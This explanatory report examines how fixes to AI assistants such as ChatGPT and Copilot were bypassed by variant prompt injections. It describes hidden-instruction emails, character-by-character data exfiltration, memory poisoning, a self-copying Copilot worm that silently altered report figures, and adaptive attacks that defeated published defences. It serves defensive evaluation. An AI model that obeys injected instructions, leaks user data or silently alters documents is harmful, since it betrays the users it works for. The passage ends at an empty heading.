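# Retesting fixes to AI systems against variant attacks, and what defences cost benign users

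## Findings, fixes, variants and the measures of a defence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now read people's email, search their files and run commands on their computers. Customers, researchers and criminals keep finding ways to make these systems do things their developers meant to prevent. A reported way of doing this is a *finding*, and whatever the developer changes in response is a *fix*. A fix can go wrong by stopping the reported attack but not a similar one, or by blocking so much that people with ordinary work to do can no longer use the system.

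Most of the relevant findings are prompt injections or jailbreaks. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a woman asks her assistant how many appointments she has today, and one calendar entry contains a line telling the assistant to email her security code to a stranger. The assistant answers her question and also sends the code. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for such assistants, pairs these two tasks. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, gets a refusal, and then asks for a scene in a novel where a burglar teaches his nephew to pick locks. If the model now explains the technique, the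 second request was a jailbreak. A *universal jailbreak* works across a whole class of harmful requests.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different fixes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, point out that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, whereas the victim of a prompt injection has made a legitimate request and still wants it done. An assistant that stops working at every suspicious email protects the user's data but leaves the user to do the work.

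### Ways to fix one finding

In an invented case, a tester sends an email to an employee whose company uses an AI assistant. The visible text is about a parcel, but the email also contains an instruction, written below in white on a white background, to find the salary file on the shared drive and email it to an outside address. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, it follows the instruction and sends the file.

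The developer could write an application rule, ordinary code around the model, that requires the user's confirmation before the assistant emails a file to an outside address. It could put a filter in front of the model. Many filters are *classifiers*, smaller models that judge whether to block a request, a document or an answer. The developer could also retrain the model on emails of this kind paired with the right responses, or replace it with a model that resists them better. Or it could restrict what the system may do, for instance by cutting off the assistant's access to the shared drive while it handles incoming mail.

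*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, sorts defences by whether they act on the text, on the model or on the execution of its actions. A restriction acts on execution, and its great advantage is that nobody has to recognise the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also tends to favour restrictions. According to its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, injection will remain a residual risk that no product fully removes, and a system that calls tools based only on a model's output exposes its owner to whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

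### Three retests of rising strength

Suppose the developer chooses the filter and trains it on the tester's email and a few hundred like it. The easiest retest is a *replay test*, in which the tester sends the same email again. A pass shows very little, since a blocklist with the tester's address on it would pass too.

A harder retest uses *near variants*, attacks that keep the aim and the weakness of the reported one and change one element. There are six elements to change:

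- **Wording.** The instruction becomes a polite note from the IT department, or a statement with no command in it.
- **Encoding.** The same words arrive in another form. Wang and colleagues list Base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits), pictures made out of characters, and tricks of file layout.
- **Entry point.** The instruction sits in a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web page instead of an email.
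- **Exit channel.** The salaries leave inside a web link, or in an invitation to an outsider, instead of as an attachment.
- **Task.** The employee asks for a draft reply, or for a list of deadlines, where she had earlier asked for a summary.
- **Model.** The same email meets the assistant after the company has moved it to a newer or cheaper model.

Each kind of fix fails to stop different changes on this list. A filter on incoming mail does not stop an instruction placed in a calendar invitation. A rule on outgoing mail works however the attacker words or encodes the instruction, but fails if the data can leave by another channel. Cutting off the assistant's access to the shared drive protects the salary file against all six changes, provided the restriction applies wherever outside content can enter, but employees can then no longer have the assistant look up a file while answering an email.

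The hardest retest is an *adaptive attack*, in which the tester sends an email, watches what the defended assistant does, revises the email and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times and perhaps using a program to make the revisions. A *static attack* is written in advance, without taking the defence into account. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a measure between the two, in which the tester runs a collection of attacks on each task and counts the task as broken if any of them works.

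He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven published defences against prompt injection, with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the assistant. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. The worst result for each defence, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from how the cases were selected, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which take far more resources to run, ran on only 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Still, several defences with low static rates let through up to half of the adaptive attacks, and a developer who looked only at the static results would have confidently picked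 one of them.

Developers often look only at results from static tests. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 use automated search to find working attacks, but the tests published with defences still rely mainly on templates written by hand.

### Incomplete patches in ordinary software

Variant attacks did not begin with AI. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has published yearly reviews of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a patch. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) found that six of that year's 24 zero-days, or 25%, closely resembled flaws that were already public. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) found that only two of 58 stood out as novel. Halfway through 2022, Stone (2022) found that at least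 nine of 18 zero-days were variants of previously patched flaws. Another Google team then took over the count, and *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (Google, 2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022, or about 41%, were variants of previously reported flaws. The review of 2025 by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), *Look What You Made Us Patch*, covers 90 zero-days but does not say what share were variants.

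The 41% is a share of the flaws that somebody caught attackers using. It leaves out patches that held, so it doesn't measure how often patches fail. Google suspects that the rise since 2020 has a mixture of causes, which may include better detection of variants as well as worse patching. The 25% rests on six cases, and Stone doubted whether attackers had exploited one of them.

The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. In September 2019 researchers caught attackers exploiting a flaw in an old script engine inside Internet Explorer. Microsoft released a patch, but the demonstration attack still worked, which simply rerunning it would have revealed. Microsoft released a second patch in November. By January 2020 attackers were using another variant, which differed only in how the script referred to its arguments. Google attributed four exploits of this type over about two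 years to the same attacker.

Other patches stopped the reported attack but left the underlying flaw. In June 2020 Microsoft changed the form in which programs pass memory locations to a Windows printing component. The error remained but had to be triggered differently, and a more complete patch followed in January 2021. In July 2025 Microsoft added a check to SharePoint, its software for sharing documents inside organisations. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported on Securelist that they got past the check by adding a single byte to the request. Microsoft issued further updates that month, which it said had "more robust protections" than the earlier ones (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

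Stone says a good patch must be *correct*, meaning it no longer allows any exploitation of the flaw, and *comprehensive*, meaning it applies the repair everywhere it is needed, so that it covers variants too. She says many vendors block only the path the reported exploit used. She also acknowledges that quick protection and thorough repair can conflict, because users stay exposed while engineers look for variants.

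### Why language models make it harder

Programmers can often fix the root cause of a software flaw. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Websites can prevent this by sending their own commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. But an NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions, and only predicts what comes next in a run of text. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

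Most defences therefore judge a text by its wording, and the same meaning can be worded in countless ways. He and colleagues got an injection past filters trained on commands by rewriting it as a plain statement with the same aim but no imperative verb. Their remedy is to train the assistant to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. In their tests, this kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks under 10%, which is a good result but still some way above zero.

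Retesting is also harder than it was for the printing flaw because most assistants choose their words partly by chance. An email that hijacks an assistant on Monday may fail on Tuesday. If an attack works one time in five, a single replay will fail four times in five even with no fix in place.

The next update may also undo a fix. Retraining stores a fix in the model's weights, the numbers that further training changes again, and a filter tuned to one model's behaviour may work poorly on its successor. In ordinary software, such a relapse can go unnoticed for years. Stone (2022) recounts in a separate post that Apple fixed a flaw in its Safari browser in 2013, a later change brought it back in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. In her mid-2022 review, Stone called for regression tests, which rerun old attacks after every change. For an AI developer, that would mean keeping each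 past finding and its variants, and testing every new model against all of them.

Retraining can immediately make a model more vulnerable to some attacks, even if it lowers the average success rate. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a large set of injections and then ran a *held-out test*, which uses situations not used in making the fix. The average success rate of the held-out static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

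### What to measure

The same training reduced the model's *benign utility*, the share of legitimate tasks a system completes when nobody is attacking it, from 61.9% to 49.5%. *Utility under attack* is the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes when an attack is present. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that a defence flags or blocks.

The numbers in this table are invented, for four defences of the email assistant:

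| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming email | 10% | 76% | 50% | 5% |
| No mail to outside addresses | 5% | 64% | 50% | 20% |
| Block everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Anyone who looked only at attack success would choose the last product. Despite its low false positive rate, the filter lowers utility under attack by ten points, because it withholds the poisoned email that the employee needed summarized. Whether the outgoing-mail rule is worth losing a further twelve points of benign utility depends on how much a leaked salary file would harm the company, which no benchmark can determine.

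A low attack success rate can also result from a model's incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. Their test suite combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Ordinary code then inspects the mailbox, calendar or bank account to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed. They didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the assistant might also work on the judge.

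Figures reported under the same name are not always comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task towards utility under attack only if the assistant completes it without any side effects that the attacker wanted, whereas He and colleagues count every completed task. If an assistant writes a perfect summary but also leaks a salary file that the attacker wanted, only the second definition counts the task.

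False positives matter more when real attacks are rare, because nearly all blocked inputs then come from honest users. Some developers deliberately accept more false positives by setting a classifier to block a band of probably benign requests, called a *safety margin*, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. A *fallback* makes false positives less disruptive by sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

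How informative a measure of benign utility is depends on the benign tasks used. Wang and colleagues observe that existing test suites consist mostly of tasks in which the user's prompt already contains everything the assistant needs to know. A defence can do very well on such tasks by making the assistant ignore everything else it reads. Real assistants often have to act on what they find, for example by following the settings in a configuration file, so the researchers built a test suite of such tasks and ran eight defences on it. No defence combined trustworthiness, high utility and speed. Some defences that check the assistant's actions refused so early that the assistant became useless for complex work, and some used up to three times as much computation as an undefended assistant.

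## Patches to ChatGPT and Copilot that a variant got past

Several times in 2025 and 2026, security researchers hijacked ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, waited for a fix, and then got past it with a small change to the attack. Their accounts show which part of the attack each fix covered and what the researchers changed.

### ShadowLeak and the exact-address rule

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. Users can also connect it to their email. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI about an attack on Deep Research that used a single email. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the researchers hid instructions in the email with tiny type, white text and layout tricks. When the user asked Deep Research to go through her Gmail inbox, it read the instructions, gathered personal details from her other emails and sent them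 to the attacker.

The hidden instructions told the agent to add the stolen details to the end of a web address that the attacker controlled, and then to open it. When someone opens an address that ends in "?name=smith", the site receives the name, and its owner can read it in the server's records. According to The Hacker News' *ShadowLeak Zero-Click Flaw Leaks Gmail Data via OpenAI ChatGPT Deep Research Agent* (2025), the version that finally worked had the agent encode the details first and presented the encoding as a way to protect them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or employer's network had nothing to detect. Earlier attacks had relied on the user's own device to load an image from the attacker's site.

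OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and, according to CIO Influence (2025), notified Radware on 3 September. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the company's account of its next attack, explains that ChatGPT would now open an address only exactly as received and would refuse to add anything to it, even when told to. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) adds that the fix stopped ChatGPT from joining words onto an address or inserting the user's data into it.

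The rule restricts what the agent may do, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malicious email. It probably inconveniences honest users only slightly, although an agent that can't compose web addresses can no longer search a shop's catalogue by putting a product's name into the address of the results page.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's rule required the agent to open addresses exactly as it received them, but an agent can follow that rule and still choose which addresses to open. Radware's researchers wrote an email listing ready-made addresses, including one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space. To send the name Smith, the agent opens the address for S, then the one for M, and so on. After five visits, the attacker's server has a record of the whole name.

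The rule did slow the leak down. With 37 addresses, each visit conveys at most one character (log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits). Copying a 2,000-character email would take 2,000 visits, whereas ShadowLeak could send a good deal of text in one. But some of the data most worth stealing is short, such as a six-digit security code, which takes six visits.

Radware reported the new attack through the company Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025, a little over three weeks after OpenAI told it about the earlier fix. Three days later, Radware sent an improved version, which it says worked 100% of the time, without saying how many times it tried. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI shipped a fix on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

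Radware also got past two of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations. An instruction that an attacker plants in memory can affect every later conversation, so OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a *connector*, a link to an outside service such as Gmail. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address stored in memory.

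OpenAI had blocked the dangerous combination of memory and email in only one order. ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards, so the researchers used a shared file to plant a standing instruction in memory: whenever the user writes anything, read a certain email and do what it says. The rule about addresses in memory didn't apply either, because the addresses were in the email. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each of the user's questions.

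### The links that ChatGPT may no longer open

According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by stopping ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless they appear in a well-known public index. If an attacker makes up a set of new addresses for one email, none of them will be in the index, so ChatGPT will refuse to open them.

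Many legitimate links fail the same test. Companies often create links for a single recipient, such as links to a parcel-tracking page, an invoice, a shared document or a form for moving an appointment. Because these links are private, companies keep them out of public indexes. A user who asks ChatGPT when her parcel will arrive may now have to open the tracking page herself. The loss to benign users depends on how often they ask for this kind of help. A benchmark whose emails contain only links to well-known sites would not measure this loss.

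The rule may also leave gaps. Particle.news describes it as covering links from emails, but Radware points out that an attacker can hide instructions in anything ChatGPT reads through a connector, including shared documents, support tickets and code repositories. An obvious retest would put the list of addresses in one of those instead. The rule is also weaker if attackers can easily get their own pages into the index. Radware's timeline ends with the December fix and records no retest.

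### The Copilot for Word worm

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both needed a way to get data out of ChatGPT. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that didn't need to extract any data, because it did its damage inside the document the user had asked for.

Copilot for Word can draft a report from other files. In an example from Måløy's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), an employee preparing a financial report includes a market analysis from a website, unaware that an attacker has hidden instructions in it. Copilot treats the instructions as part of her request. In Måløy's demonstration, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), Copilot halved every financial figure in the report. It then copied the instructions into the new document in white, eight-point type and mentioned neither change.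 The white type hides the instructions from people, but Copilot can still read them because Word removes colour and font size before passing the text to the model.

The copying makes the attack a *worm*, something that spreads by reproducing itself. Måløy gave Copilot the infected report for the first quarter as a source for the second quarter's report, without the original market analysis. Copilot halved the new figures and copied the instructions again. The instructions were now in an ordinary internal document, which colleagues had no reason to distrust. The worm spreads only when somebody starts another draft or edit with Copilot. But that person needn't choose the infected file, because Copilot can search a user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. In one test it selected the malicious analysis from outside the folder that held the other sources.

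Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and published it on 28 July, having twice extended the original 90 days. He tested it repeatedly in between:

| Date in 2026 | Microsoft's latest change | Instructions used | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March (report) | None yet | Original | Not stated | Worked |
| 9 April | New "Edit with Copilot" feature, live on 3 April | Original | Not stated | Failed |
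| 9 April | The same | New task: manipulate financial figures | Not stated | Worked |
| 15 July | Upgrade to GPT-5.5, live on 14 July | Modified | GPT-5.6 | Worked, including the copying |
| 28 July | The same | Not stated | Not stated | Worked |

iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* calls the April variant a reworded prompt. Måløy's own timeline is more specific: the variant gave Copilot a new task. Microsoft's change had stopped the reported instructions, but not an attack that used the same weakness to make Copilot do something else. It took Måløy no longer than the day on which he confirmed that the original had stopped working.

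The July result is harder to interpret. Microsoft's fix was an upgrade to GPT-5.5, but Måløy's test the next day used modified instructions and ran on GPT-5.6, the newest model available. The new instructions might have worked on GPT-5.5 too, or GPT-5.6 might be easier to hijack than GPT-5.5. Running the new instructions on GPT-5.5 and the old ones on GPT-5.6 would help to separate these explanations. Customers were exposed in either case, but the remedies would differ. If GPT-5.6 was easier to hijack, Microsoft's fix had worked until the next update undid it.

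Telepolis.pl's *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reports that Måløy offered Microsoft another two weeks after the July test. When the two weeks ran out, he published the method because he reasoned that organisations couldn't protect themselves against a risk they had never heard of. He withheld the exact instructions.

Måløy thinks blocking particular instructions can never fix the vulnerability, because a model has to read a document to judge whether it contains an attack, and by then the document has already influenced the judgement. He thinks a separate detector in front of the model would have the same problem, because it would have to be roughly as capable as the model it protects to recognise such an attack.

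This argument is strong against defences that rely on interpreting text, but ordinary code could detect white text on a white background without interpreting it. An attacker could get round that check by putting the instructions in visible small print at the end of a long document, where few people would read them. The check would also flag some harmless files. Smith notes in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that templates, accessibility work, redactions and formatting mistakes can leave text that readers don't notice.

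Måløy proposes that Copilot attach a record of sources and changes to each document it writes. The record would help someone trace an infection, but it would not prevent one. He advises customers to inspect every attached document before drafting with Copilot, and to check the result before sharing it, until Microsoft has a better fix. Careful checks take up some of the time that Copilot is supposed to save.

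### Lockdown Mode and the exit it missed

OpenAI also offers a much blunter defence called Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that cuts most of ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. It was introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads among the features the setting limits or turns off. ChatGPT can still browse stored copies of web pages, but search results may be out of date or missing, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI says the setting is not for everyone.

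Lockdown Mode blocks only the last step of an attack, in which data leaves through a network request. A stored web page can still contain an injection, according to FutureFive New Zealand's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026), and instructions in an uploaded file can still lead ChatGPT to a wrong answer. ShadowLeak would fail in Lockdown Mode whatever its email contained, because the setting turns off Deep Research.

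Check Point, another security company, nevertheless found a way around Lockdown Mode. When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show a preview inside the conversation. The page may contain code that an attacker has influenced, so OpenAI ran the preview in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area with few permissions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that ChatGPT intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed new windows and let them run outside it. Check Point opened its window from a second frame nested inside the preview, where the interception didn't apply. The new window wasn't subject to Lockdown Mode's restrictions and could send the conversation to an attacker.

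The attack could begin with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. In ChatGPT Classic, an older desktop application, chatting with the malicious GPT was enough to leak the conversation. In a browser, users first had to open the preview, according to the Russian news report *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*, which dates Check Point's publication to 5 November.

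OpenAI removed the two permissions behind the problem on 18 September 2026. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that Check Point reran its technique and found that it no longer worked. This was only a replay test, but there is more reason than usual to expect near variants to fail too. An earlier fix, which intercepted the page's attempts to open a window, had blocked one path but left the permission in place, much like the incomplete software patches Stone describes. Removing the permission took away something every such path needed. OpenAI could make this repair because the flaw was in ordinary web code rather than in a language model.

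Data may still be able to leave ChatGPT by other routes. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a route to the public internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through this route.

### Fixing the wording, the model or the exit

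Microsoft's April change was the easiest of these fixes to get past. It was shown to stop only one set of instructions, and within a week of its release Måløy had another that worked.

Upgrading the model could do more. The new model processes every document, so a general improvement in its resistance helps wherever an attacker hides the instructions and however he words them. An upgrade also takes no features away from users. But it changes the odds of an attack working and doesn't rule one out. A single success like Måløy's shows that an attack can work on GPT-5.6, but not how often.

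Closing the exits through which data can leave is more promising than blocking particular wordings, because exits are easier to list. The exact-address rule forced Radware to send single characters instead of whole passages. Check Point needed a flaw in how the preview handled nested frames to defeat Lockdown Mode. However, developers keep adding features, and each one may create a new exit. Broader restrictions also take more away from honest users. The exact-address rule affects them very little, the public-index rule prevents them from using private links, and Lockdown Mode removes entire features.

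Blocking the routes by which data can leave also does not prevent harm inside the system. Radware showed that an attacker could alter the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory so that ChatGPT gave the user harmful advice. Similarly, Copilot would still halve the figures in a financial report if a source file contained an instruction to do so. To prevent this, Microsoft would have to restrict which files Copilot may use as sources, but users often want outside material, such as a market analysis, in their drafts.

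### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show that most fixes fail, because researchers choose what to publish and a fix that fails makes a better story than one that holds. If Radware had failed to get past the exact-address rule in September 2025, it probably would not have written a report about it. Security companies also have products to sell, and Radware's account of ZombieAgent ends with an invitation to test the company's protection for AI agents.

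iTnews reports that Måløy found two further vulnerabilities in Copilot in 2026. One let a malicious web page plant an unwanted memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer without requiring them to do anything. The other let emails from outside an organisation manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for example by shifting the times in a summary of the user's calendar. Microsoft's fix for the second requires customers to have enabled a flag that marks external senders.

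One of the three Copilot fixes in that article failed. Counting only headlines would suggest that Microsoft's fixes always fail, because the article's headline is about the worm that Microsoft "can't kill". One in three isn't a reliable rate either, because iTnews mentions no attempt to get past the other two fixes with variants. They may be robust, or nobody may have tried very hard.

Some failures also never become public. Criminals who get past a fix have no reason to announce it, and a developer that finds a hole in its own patch may close it quietly. So the published cases could overstate the failure rate or understate it. Suppose a developer ships 100 fixes in a year and researchers publish ways past five of them. An outsider who sees only those publications can't tell whether the researchers tested all 100 fixes thoroughly, which would make the failure rate 5%, or only ten typical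 ones, which would make it 50%.

One working variant is enough to refute the claim that a fix covers a whole class of attack, and other developers can use the details to decide what to test. To estimate how often variants get past fixes, someone would have to choose a list of defences in advance, attack every one, and report the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. This is easier with defences that researchers have published than with patches to commercial products, because outsiders often don't know exactly what the developer changed.

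## Twelve published defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and reported the result for each, whereas Radware and Måløy picked products to attack and published when they succeeded. Most of the defences' original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and one of them had helped to develop one of the defences.

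Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, rather than at random. They left out one type, "plan-then-execute" designs, in which an assistant decides which tools to use before it reads any outside content. Injected text arrives too late to change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the test scenarios whatever its wording. The researchers point out that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. With these designs excluded, the results apply to defences that rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack, not to restrictions on what the system can do.

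### The attack loop

All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and writes new candidates based on the best ones. The score needs to reflect partial progress. If it records only success or failure, and every early attempt fails, the attacker can't tell which candidates to build on. In the earlier salary file example, an email that made the assistant open the file should get some credit, even if the assistant then refused to send it.

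Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would make the desired output more likely. This requires full access to the model and a great many trials. The standard method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers consider it unreliable and used it on only one defence.
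- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that scored well. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and it could read the methodology section of the paper that had proposed the defence.
- **Search.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites earlier attempts, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of attempts so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
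- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Using an optimiser does not by itself make an attack adaptive. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which researchers optimised attacks against a model with no defence, then tried them on Gemini 2.0 with various defences in place. The optimisation therefore took no account of how any of the defences worked.

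### Results for each kind of defence

Three of the twelve defences add something to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues ran the static attacks in AgentDojo, the test suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, against these two defences and saw success rates as low as 1%. Their own search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. It often presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the assistant treats the extra step as part of the request. The third defence, RPO, uses an optimiser to find a prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, an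 attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and one using gradients succeeded 96% of the time.

Another three defences retrain the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against both Circuit Breakers, which is meant to prevent jailbreaks, and StruQ, where the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Most of the successful attacks on the injection defences imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against others and only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful protection.

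Four more defences are classifiers that look for injections: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the others. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, which a classifier can hardly block without also blocking real ones. With PIGuard, benign utility fell from 74% to 39%.

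The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel shows the incoming text to a second model and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. The original paper reported almost no missed attacks. Reinforcement learning produced texts that let the second model repeat the key but still made the main model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, such as sorting messages into spam and normal when the user had asked whether they were positive or negative. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

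MELON, whose paper has "Provable Defense" in its title, runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the outside content. With Llama-3.3-70B as the assistant, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design, because some texts happened to work only in the first run. When the attack was given the design, it produced texts that told the assistant to behave differently if it was writing a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

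The researchers ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with several models. The table gives the results for two of the models. The median includes only the scenarios in which the attack eventually worked.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
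| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer could have added any defence to this model and reported a perfect score on the static test. The search attack, however, succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

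The same column is also the best evidence that some of these defences give some protection. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search attack's success to about half of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget, for example several parallel runs per scenario, would overcome this protection too. That seems likely, because separate runs of the search varied a lot, but they did not test it.

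The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because an optimiser can learn to raise its score without defeating the defence. Against StruQ, the attacking model got high scores by repeating the target phrase over and over. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so these scores did not show whether the defence worked.

### People against programs

The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. In each, at least one human entrant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The entrants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was in place.

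This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, which beat the other two. A developer who hires one good tester should therefore not expect that person to find everything a few hundred people would.

### One text against two models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already beaten eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025). Their attacker had full access to the assistant and the defence, and mostly used gradients to optimise a string of tokens placed next to the malicious instruction.

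Their main contribution is to show why adding a detector doesn't force the attacker to start again. The attacker can optimise the attack both to make the assistant use their tool and to make the detector report that nothing is wrong. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but after optimisation it flagged 1% of the attacks on one assistant and 10% on the other.

Two of the other defences were meant to stop this kind of optimised string. One paraphrases incoming text, which normally destroys a string that depends on exact tokens. Zhan and colleagues added a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first. The other defence flags text that is very improbable as language, as optimised strings often are, so Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that produces readable text.

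Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. With Vicuna-7B as the assistant, ordinary attacks had succeeded 56% of the time without a defence and 12% of the time after retraining. With Llama3-8B, ordinary attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time without a defence, so adaptive attacks on the defended model succeeded more than five times as often as ordinary attacks on the undefended one.

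The test used only 100 cases and two small open models, looked only at the assistant's next one or two outputs, and did not measure how the defences affected benign users. On its own, it did not rule out that larger models would resist the attacks, or that attackers who couldn't see a model's internals would fail. The results from Nasr and colleagues made both possibilities much less plausible.

### Pop-ups that look harmless

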